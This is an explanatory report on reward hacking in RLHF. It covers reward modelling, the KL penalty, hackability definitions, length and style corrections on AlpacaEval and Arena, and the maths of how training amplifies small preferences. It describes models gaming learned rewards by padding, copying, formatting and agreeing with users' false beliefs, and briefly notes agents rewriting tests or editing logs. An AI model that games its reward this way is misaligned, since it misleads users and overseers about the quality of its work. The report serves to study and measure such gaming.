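# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how models gain reward through length, formatting, repetition and agreement

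## How human preferences become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers in pairs, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that people can recognise but nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful reply or a good summary. Its weakness is that it trains the language model to raise a score that only approximates what people want.

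Reward hacking occurs when a model's reward score rises but its answers get no better, or get worse. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists signs of it in early chat models, including stock openings such as "Certainly!", hedging, repetition and agreement with the user. The term became common in AI safety after 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues included reward hacking in a list of five practical research problems. One of their examples was a cleaning robot that turns off its vision so that it won't detect any mess.

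The idea comes from economics. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, and training makes it the target.

RLHF is now one of several stages of training that follow a model's initial learning from web text. As of 2026, Lambert divides this later training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

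### From a comparison to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback on Atari games and simulated robots. Raters compared video clips one or two seconds long. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts.

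In a post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is tomorrow. He says he is nervous and that he and the girl will cycle to the beach, and he signs off with thanks. One model's summary (y1) mentions the first date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips, and ends with "Thanks!" Another model's summary (y2) mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. Suppose a rater reads the post and picks y1. The rater gives no reason or score, so the record contains only the post, the two summaries and the choice.

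Numerical ratings would carry more information than comparisons, but people struggle to give them consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models. Good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted during training as the model's answers changed.

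To get from choices back to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability of each choice:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a two-point gap raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

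The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, instead of predicting the next word. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all recorded comparisons. If the rater chose y1 over y2 and the reward model scores y1 one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores y1 one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the rater's order.

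Across many raters, the gap in r between two answers reflects how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. A trivial advantage therefore produces a large gap if nearly every rater notices it, while a serious factual error that raters overlook produces none.

The best-known application is InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT with small changes. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at a time. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

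### From a score to a trained policy

The language model in training is the policy, π: for any prompt x, it is a probability distribution over answers y. The base policy, π₀, is the same model as it stood before reward training. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average learned reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the base policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the policy shifts towards answers that the base policy would rarely write.

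The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the base policy, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news summaries. With that value, an answer that has become ten times more likely than it was under the base policy loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward. With β = 0.03, their value for Reddit posts, it loses about 0.07.

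Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and rewarded positive sentiment, as measured by a classifier of product reviews, the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

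Several algorithms optimize this objective or a similar one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was standard in the early language-model work. The policy generates answers and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes an answer more likely if it scored higher than a separate value model predicted, and less likely if it scored lower. A clipping rule keeps each update small. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that PPO needs a lot of memory because the value model is often as large as the policy.

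Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO drops the value model. Instead, it samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so the reward affects training only through differences between those answers. If every answer earns the same score, the reward produces no update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes this case for mathematics problems.

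*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) as the reward. This expression follows from the exact formula for the best policy under the objective above. DPO fits this implicit reward to the same human choices through the same Bradley-Terry model, so flaws in those choices still affect the result. Lambert counts DPO among the methods prone to over-optimisation.

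Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. A larger N means stronger selection. Lambert notes that PPO typically moves much further from the base policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N does.

### Why the score differs from quality

Let R denote the quality of an answer, meaning what the developers want from it. The learned reward r can differ from R because raters choose badly or because the reward model predicts their choices badly. More human data helps with the prediction errors but may do nothing about the bad choices.

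Raters work fast. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison, and the researchers assumed that 10% of responses were random. Judging text takes longer, which makes shortcuts more tempting. Ziegler and colleagues saw this when they trained a policy to summarize text using 60,000 human comparisons. The policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. They liked the first three sentences of the source slightly better than the policy's summaries.

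The researchers' explanation is that copying is very easy to check, so raters who looked mainly for copying could work quickly. They also offer an explanation more charitable to the raters, which is that the instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing against copying, and copied sentences are usually true. By the researchers' count, 55 of 60 summaries from the copying policy were accurate, compared with 27 of 60 from a policy trained only on human-written summaries. Both explanations are probably right. The raters got accurate summaries, but copying fell short of what the researchers meant by summarising.

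Hiring more raters averages out careless mistakes but not a taste that the raters share. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups and tested how well a reward model trained on four groups could predict the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data. The small drop is reassuring about the influence of any one eccentric rater, but it also means that a bias common to the whole pool passes straight into r. The researchers describe the procedure as alignment to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and do not claim to have captured "human values".

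The reward model also makes errors of its own. Comparisons are expensive, and collecting more of them reduces these errors slowly. Stiennon and colleagues, who collected about 65,000, found that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

Many different reward functions also fit the same comparisons. Some differences between them are harmless. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Problems arise when features occur together. In the beach example, y1 covers more of the post than y2 and also ends with "Thanks!", so a reward for coverage and a reward for saying thanks both explain the rater's choice. Only comparisons in which the two features don't occur together can distinguish these rewards, and the data may not contain enough of them.

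This kind of ambiguity may do little harm on answers like those that people rated. But training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including text that no rater has seen. Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect by training several policies against one of their earlier reward models, each with a different β, and asking people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, people's preference for them fell, although the reward model predicted otherwise, and eventually the model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

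Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, as Lambert points out. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward itself is wrong.

Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model during training can stop the policy from exploiting the reward model, but only where raters dislike what the policy has started doing. Christiano and colleagues found that this stopped their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ziegler and colleagues also collected fresh comparisons throughout training, but their summariser still learned to copy because the raters approved of the copying.

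Developers also use AI judges in place of human raters. These judges are language models instructed to compare or grade answers, and the policy trains on their judgments. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that such a reward inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases instead of the raters'.

This report covers reward hacking through the text of an answer, where the reward comes from learned preferences or from a judge. An agent can also collect reward without doing the task by rewriting the tests it has to pass, editing a log or interfering with the program that grades it. Wang and colleagues classify these cases separately as environment-level exploitation. In such cases, the original test may have been a sound measure until the agent altered it, so better security around the test is a sensible response. A policy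 that pads its answers or flatters its reader changes only its answer, and the grader still runs as its developers built it, so securing the test files would not make that reward harder to earn.

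## Telling gaming from genuine improvement

When training raises the learned reward, the answers may have improved, the policy may have learned to add padding that scores well, or, often, both. Researchers have proposed two relevant formal definitions of reward hacking, but almost every reward fails the stricter one, and a policy can pad heavily and still pass the looser one. Developers therefore also need tests of particular properties of answers, such as length.

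### Definitions that compare whole policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a learned reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the learned reward but lower quality. If no switch can do this, the reward is unhackable, and raising it can never make the answers worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A reward that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, is unhackable, because a choice of rooms that gets more reward than another is never worth less to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

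That robot either cleans a room or leaves it, but a language model can give each possible answer with any probability, which makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with quality 0, 0.4 and 1, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. The reward model ranks all three correctly, but training can still raise the reward while lowering quality. A policy that gives the worst answer half the time and the best answer half the time averages 0.5 on both measures. If training replaces that mixture with the middle answer every time, average reward rises to 0.6 and average quality falls to 0.4.

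Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a reward is unhackable only if it orders every policy exactly as quality does, or if either the reward or quality is the same for every policy. The result still holds when the set is limited to policies that already earn a high learned reward. For a finite list of policies, an unhackable reward that meets neither condition always exists, but training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously instead of choosing from a list.

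Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable, so calling a reward model hackable doesn't distinguish a good one from a bad one. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of policies even if training would never lead from one to the other. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if a dishwashing reward undervalues a policy that would. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, and they recommend checking the trained policy before deployment.

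Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, judge a reward by what happens when someone optimises it. Their definition has two parts:

- The learned reward must be a reasonable proxy to begin with, meaning that it correlates positively with quality over the base policy's own behaviour.
- Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy has lower average quality than the base policy.

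The correlation requirement excludes cases such as training a model on the negative of quality, which would make the model worse but which nobody would call hacking a proxy. The base policy is a natural threshold because a developer whose trained model falls below it would have done better to skip the training. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, average speed is the proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated among ordinary drivers, but a policy optimised for average speed has its autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars stuck behind them wait indefinitely.

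They also tested the definition on RLHF, using a small reward model for the learned reward and a larger one as a stand-in for quality. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the base policy, lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty they tried raised it to 16.81. Only the drop to 9.16 counts as hacking under their definition.

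The definition works well for collapses like the fall to 9.16, but it misses hacking by a policy that also improves slightly. Suppose training raises average quality from 5.0 to 5.1 because the policy makes slightly fewer mistakes, but also adds 200 words of filler to every answer. The learned reward rises by two points, almost all of it for the filler. Under the definition this isn't hacking, because quality is still above the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues accept this consequence because they don't want to count every mediocre result as hacking. Their threshold is useful for deciding whether to keep the trained model, but it doesn't measure how much of the reward came from better answers. Average quality can also hide a loss, for example when better code makes up for worse medical advice.

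### Spurious features, and why length is hard to classify

To say that the filler is the problem, one needs a definition about properties of answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, start from a list of measurable features f₁, …, f_K, such as length, politeness and hedging. A feature fᵢ is spurious if

E[R | prompt, all features except fᵢ] does not depend on fᵢ.

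A feature fᵢ is spurious if, once the prompt and the other features are fixed, knowing its value does not change the expected quality. Otherwise, it is structurally relevant. In the earlier example of the post about a first date, the summary that covered more of the post also ended with "Thanks!". If summaries with equal coverage are equally good with or without "Thanks!", then that ending is spurious, no matter how often it appears in the better summary.

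Whether a feature is classed as relevant or spurious depends on which other features are on the list. Longer answers to a mathematics problem, for example, tend to contain more of the working, which makes them better. If the list includes the number of correct steps, length may turn out to be spurious, because extra words add nothing among answers with the same steps. If the list has only length, formatting and tone, length acts as a proxy for the number of correct steps and counts as relevant. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that features like length combine the effects of several mechanisms, so their definition may class length as relevant when part of its effect is padding. They regard this as an error on the cautious side, since it leads to too few accusations of gaming.

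Whether a feature counts as gaming or genuine improvement also depends on which answers one averages over. In answers written by people or the base policy, length may be a fair sign of effort and detail. After training has rewarded length for a while, the extra words may be mostly filler, and length no longer indicates anything good. A reward model trained on the earlier answers will keep rewarding length anyway.

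Whether extra length is gaming depends on what the extra words add. A reward model may give the same reward for a hundred words that supply a missing step as for a hundred that restate the question, though only the missing step improves the answer. In practice, developers decide by fiat which features count as gaming. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, anyone who tries to remove a feature's influence has already judged it spurious. Four kinds of test can inform that judgment.

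### Asking an independent judge

The obvious check is to have a separate judge compare the trained policy's answers with the base policy's. The judge can be a group of people, another reward model or a prompted language model. If the learned reward rises but the comparison shows no improvement, the policy has probably exploited a flaw specific to its own reward model.

Checking a policy with a separate judge fails when the judge has the same flaw as the reward model. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with a baseline model's on 805 instructions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) ran the baseline model against itself. When told to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, it won 22.9% of the time against its own standard answers. When told to give as much detail as possible,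 it won 64.3% of the time. A policy trained to pad its answers would therefore score much higher with this judge, even though the judge had no part in its training.

Human judges aren't a safe alternative to AI judges. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) report in *Style Outweighs Substance* that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. If that holds generally, adding a second AI judge mostly adds another assessment of style.

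An independent judge also stops being independent once developers optimise for it. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy directly on the larger reward model they used to measure quality, because they had found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation. Something similar can happen with human votes. On the Arena website, formerly Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry had been customised to optimise for human preference, and that Arena was changing its policies as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

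According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has since July 2026 also ranked models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. These reward models are cheap to run and independent of any one developer's reward model, but they will tend to reproduce the tastes that voters share.

The best independent evaluations check specific properties of an answer, such as whether each factual claim is true, rather than relying on an overall impression. Such checks exist for only some of the qualities developers want.

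### Matched pairs

A researcher can test a judge, such as a reward model, with a matched pair, which is two versions of an answer that differ in only one property. To test for length, the researcher could rewrite an answer in twice as many words without adding a fact. If the reward model consistently scores the longer version higher, it is rewarding length. The researcher doesn't need a separate measure of quality because the content hasn't changed.

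Changing only one property of an answer is hard. A longer version of the same answer also repeats itself more and may read as more careful or less clear. In the AlpacaEval experiment, two instructions produce short and long answers from the same model, but asking for as much detail as possible can add useful detail as well as filler, so the whole gap between 22.9% and 64.3% can't be attributed to length.

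The test's larger limitation is that it doesn't involve the trained policy. A reward model may reward emojis too highly while the policy, held near a base policy that seldom uses them, never learns to exploit this. In the opposite and more worrying case, a reward model can pass the test on every pair the researcher thought to write and still reward too highly something that appears only after thousands of training steps. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of answers can certify that a developer has removed a bias.

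Matched pairs are good evidence of what caused a change but poor evidence of its size. If a policy's answers have doubled in length and matched pairs show that its reward model rewards padding, the two findings together make a good case that the policy is gaming, though neither would be enough alone.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Another approach is to divide the answers into groups (strata) by the suspect feature and measure how much the reward rises within each. Suppose short answers initially score 0 on average and long answers score 1, and the base policy writes long answers 20% of the time. After training, that share is 80%, and the average score within each group has risen by 0.05.

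| | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | 80%, scoring 0 | 20%, scoring 1 | 0.20 |
| Trained policy | 20%, scoring 0.05 | 80%, scoring 1.05 | 0.85 |

The reward rose by 0.65. The shift towards long answers accounts for 0.60 of this, because 60% of the answers moved from a class that scored 0 to one that scored 1. The remaining 0.05, about 8% of the gain, is not due to length. Prasann Singhal and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on real policies and found that longer answers drove most of the gain in reward.

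Accounting for length does not reliably separate genuine improvement from gaming. If long answers scored higher because they included steps that the short ones left out, much of the 0.60 is genuine improvement. The policy could also have used bullet points or compliments to earn the 0.05, or 8%, that remains after accounting for length.

The split can also depend on the weights, though it doesn't in the example, because both classes improved equally. Suppose instead that short answers didn't improve and long ones improved by 0.10, with the total gain still 0.68. Averaging with the base policy's shares gives a within-class gain of 0.02, so 3% of the total is not due to length. Averaging with the trained policy's shares gives 0.08, or 12%.

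Comparing scores within a length class also has a selection problem, because the policy determines how long each answer is, and not at random. After training, the few short answers left may be replies to easy questions, such as the capital of France. Their average score can rise without any answer improving, because the hard questions now get long answers. Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids some of this, but many prompts will then have no short answer from the trained policy.

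A metric that averages over classes of answers can also be manipulated when one class is small. Dubois and colleagues tested a version of AlpacaEval that averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This sharply lowered the ordinary win rate but raised the two-class win rate by 40.8 points, because the few intact answers longer than the baseline's made up one entire class and so counted for half the score.

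### Regression: length-controlled AlpacaEval

A regression estimates the effect of length from all the comparisons together, without cutting them into classes. Dubois and colleagues used one to work out what a model's AlpacaEval win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For each model, they fit the judge's preferences with

P(model beats baseline on prompt x) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · γₓ)

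Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. θ is the evaluated model's strength relative to the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much the difference affects the judge's choice for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so going from slightly longer to much longer matters more than going from much longer to enormous. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the prompt, γₓ, which the researchers estimate once from all the models together. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 prompts.

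Asking a model to be brief or detailed now changes its score much less:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose | Length-controlled win rate, concise to verbose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |

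The correction also changed the rankings on the March 2024 leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged just over half the length of the baseline's, rose 20 places. A Mistral model tuned with DPO, which also used best-of-16 sampling and wrote longer answers than the baseline, fell eight. The models that lost the most were open models that had gone through preference training. As Dubois and colleagues note, this is consistent with the hypothesis that these models had exploited the judge's bias towards length, but the table can't show whether their developers had aimed at the benchmark or had simply trained on similar preferences.

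The length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, with a p-value of 0.07 for the difference. This is decent evidence that the corrected benchmark predicts human votes better, but weaker evidence that the correction isolates quality, because Arena's voters also favour long answers. The correlation may have risen only because GPT-4 Turbo had rewarded length more than people do.

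The correction is least reliable for the models that pad their answers most consistently. Suppose a model's answers are always so much longer than the baseline's that the tanh term is close to 1 on every prompt, and the model wins 65% of the time. Leaving prompt difficulty aside, a strength of θ = 0 with a length effect of φ = 0.6 fits these results, and so does a strength of θ = 0.6 with no length effect. The length-controlled win rate is 50% in the first case and 65% in the second, and the data fit both equally well. They can be told apart only if the model sometimes writes shorter answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) identifies this requirement, which statisticians call positivity, and notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model meets it. When a model doesn't, the paper suggests prompting it for shorter or longer answers.

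The length correction can also be gamed. When GPT-4's answers were truncated, their raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the poor results to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A small penalty on φ makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. Adding this penalty lowered the predicted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

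Lamparth and colleagues still used length-controlled win rates in 2026 to re-examine published corrections to reward models. They treat the win rate as a proxy for the change in quality because it is based on a policy's own answers, but note that it doesn't measure whether other features, such as expressed confidence, have also shifted.

### Regression: style control on Arena

Arena's voters are people, but the correction works in much the same way. The site calculates its scores with a Bradley-Terry model, to which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four properties of the answers: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

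P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + Σ wₖ zₖ)

s_A and s_B are the models' scores, zₖ is the difference between the two answers in property k, and wₖ is the weight of that property in people's votes. Before normalising, the method divides each difference by the sum of the two values. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The regression estimates the scores and the weights together, so that a model no longer gets credit for votes that its length or formatting can explain.

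In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. Between two equally strong models, one unit of normalised length difference gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning, while one unit of normalised list difference gives the answer with more lists a 51% chance. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to have more lists, so a regression that controls for only one of them assigns it part of the other's effect.

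Small weights can still move models that differ little in strength. These are some of the overall rankings from August 2024:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

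On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. Two small models had ranked alongside much stronger ones partly because of how their answers looked. The top model stayed first in every version of the ranking, so style alone doesn't explain its lead.

Arena's method uses one length weight for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's estimates a separate length effect for each. A model that always writes at length is less of a problem for Arena's method, because other models' answers help determine the weight. But the method assumes that a given amount of extra length deserves the same discount whichever model wrote it. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make the answer both longer and better. The method discounts the length of such explanations at the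 same rate as padding.

Style control has since become a regular part of the leaderboard. In 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended it to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, with the same caveat that a positive tone may accompany good answers. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found in July 2025 that the style weights had stayed fairly stable. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Arena's staff were still maintaining the public dataset of style-controlled text rankings in 2026, when they updated it after the user andreferretti reported a missing Gemini model in *Text style control is out of sync*.

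The style weights don't apply to every kind of question. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models used web search, and it went back to calculating its search leaderboard without the style correction while it studied the difference.

In May 2026 Arena used the same regression technique to adjust for two biases in a new set of votes, one towards the answer on the left of the screen and one towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Few people would object to removing the first effect, because an answer's position on the screen doesn't make it better. The same arithmetic adjusts for length, but a longer answer is sometimes better, and the regression removes the value of the useful words along with the value of the padding.

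## How training amplifies a small preference

A slight tilt in the reward can become a habit that appears in nearly every answer. The arithmetic follows from the training objective, E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), which has an exact solution. For each prompt x, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is the base policy with its answers reweighted. If one answer scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and 55 for β = 0.25. Real training only approximates this policy, but the formula shows which way the training pushes and roughly how hard.

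### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

Take any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, such as opening with a compliment, and let g be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that its rate changes by

change in rate = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the base policy's own answers. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) The proof takes one line. The new rate is the base policy's average of g · exp(r/β) / Z, and subtracting the old rate, the average of g, leaves the covariance. If the base rate is p, the same expression becomes

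change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among base answers that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average among those that don't.

When β is large, optimisation is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The behaviour's probability p then changes by about p(1 − p)/β times the gap in mean reward between answers with and without the behaviour. So light training makes a behaviour more common if the base policy's answers that show it score higher on average than those that don't. Raters who like agreement can teach a reward model to favour agreement with users' false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues studied this kind of agreement and found that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

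The formula applies to improvement as well as gaming, so correct answers become more common by the same rule as padded ones. A behaviour can also become more common without the reward model responding to it directly. If summaries that end with "Thanks!" also tend to cover more of the post, a reward for coverage alone will make "Thanks!" more common. A rising rate is therefore weak evidence that the reward model favours a behaviour, and a developer needs something like matched pairs to test whether it does.

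Strong optimisation can reverse the direction in which a feature's frequency changes, because exp(r/β) gives much more weight to the few highest scores. Suppose that 30% of base answers contain a joke, and that answers without one score 0. Of the answers with a joke, 95% score −0.5 and 5% score 2, so their mean reward is −0.375. Weak optimisation, at β = 1, reduces the share of answers with a joke to 29%. At β = 0.5, the few high-scoring jokes raise it to 57%, although a developer who compared only the mean rewards would have predicted a decrease.

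### A worked case

Suppose a behaviour appears in 30% of the base policy's answers and adds 0.5 to the learned reward, all else equal. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would then choose the answer with the behaviour 62% of the time. A developer reading a few dozen comparisons could easily miss such a mild preference.

Reweighting multiplies the odds of the behaviour by e^(0.5/β). With β = 0.25, that is e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.43 (30:70) to 3.17, and the rate rises from 30% to 76%. The policy's average reward rises by 0.23 points, while the KL penalty for the change is only 0.11 points, so the penalty limits the behaviour but does not come close to preventing it.

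Best-of-N sampling gives the same result with N = 4. Suppose each answer has a 30% chance of showing the behaviour and the answers are otherwise equal. The reward model then picks an answer with the behaviour whenever at least one of the four has it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

| KL-penalised optimum | Rate of the behaviour | Best-of-N | Rate of the behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
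| β = 1 | 41% | N = 2 | 51% |
| β = 0.5 | 54% | N = 4 | 76% |
| β = 0.25 | 76% | N = 8 | 94% |
| β = 0.1 | 98% | N = 16 | 99.7% |

The two methods agree at 76% partly by coincidence, since they respond to different things. For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues derive

change in rate = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the answer's reward quantile, meaning the share of base answers that score no higher. (The formula needs rewards without ties, so in the worked case one has to break ties at random.) Best-of-N looks only at rank. With everything else equal, a bonus of 0.01 would have produced the same 76% as a bonus of 0.5.

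The rest of the reward is rarely equal across answers, and this variation affects best-of-N much more than the KL-penalised optimum. If the variation is independent of the behaviour and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, best-of-4 raises the rate only to about 41%, because an answer without the behaviour often scores higher for other reasons. The KL-penalised optimum still reaches 76%, because independent variation multiplies m₁ and m₀ by the same factor and leaves the odds unchanged.

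### Which behaviours training finds first

The factor p(1 − p) is zero for a behaviour that the base policy never shows, so reweighting can't create that behaviour. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer confirmed this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), using a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A trait that correlated with quality became more common even though the reward did not depend on it. A trait that no answer showed could not become more or less common.

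A language model gives almost every string at least a tiny probability, so the practical obstacle to amplifying a behaviour is its rarity. With β = 0.25, a behaviour found in 30% of answers needs a reward advantage of 0.2 points to reach 50%, while one found in 1 in 10,000 needs 2.3 points. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, but GRPO learns only from answers it has sampled. With groups of eight, the rare behaviour would appear in about one group in 1,250.

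This protection weakens as training goes on. Once the policy writes slightly longer answers, it will sometimes write much longer ones that the base policy hardly ever produced, and later updates can reinforce those. Updates also change parameters that many answers share, so an answer can become more likely before the policy has ever produced it.

Rarity also helps explain why training finds surface changes before better content. Suppose that 30% of base answers to a hard question use bullet points, worth 0.5 points, and 1% contain the right solution, worth 1 point. At β = 1, the share of answers with bullet points rises to 41%, but the share with the right solution rises only to 2.7%, even though the reward model gives the solution twice as many points. At β = 0.25, the shares are 76% and 36%. With still stronger optimisation, right solutions become more common than bullet points.

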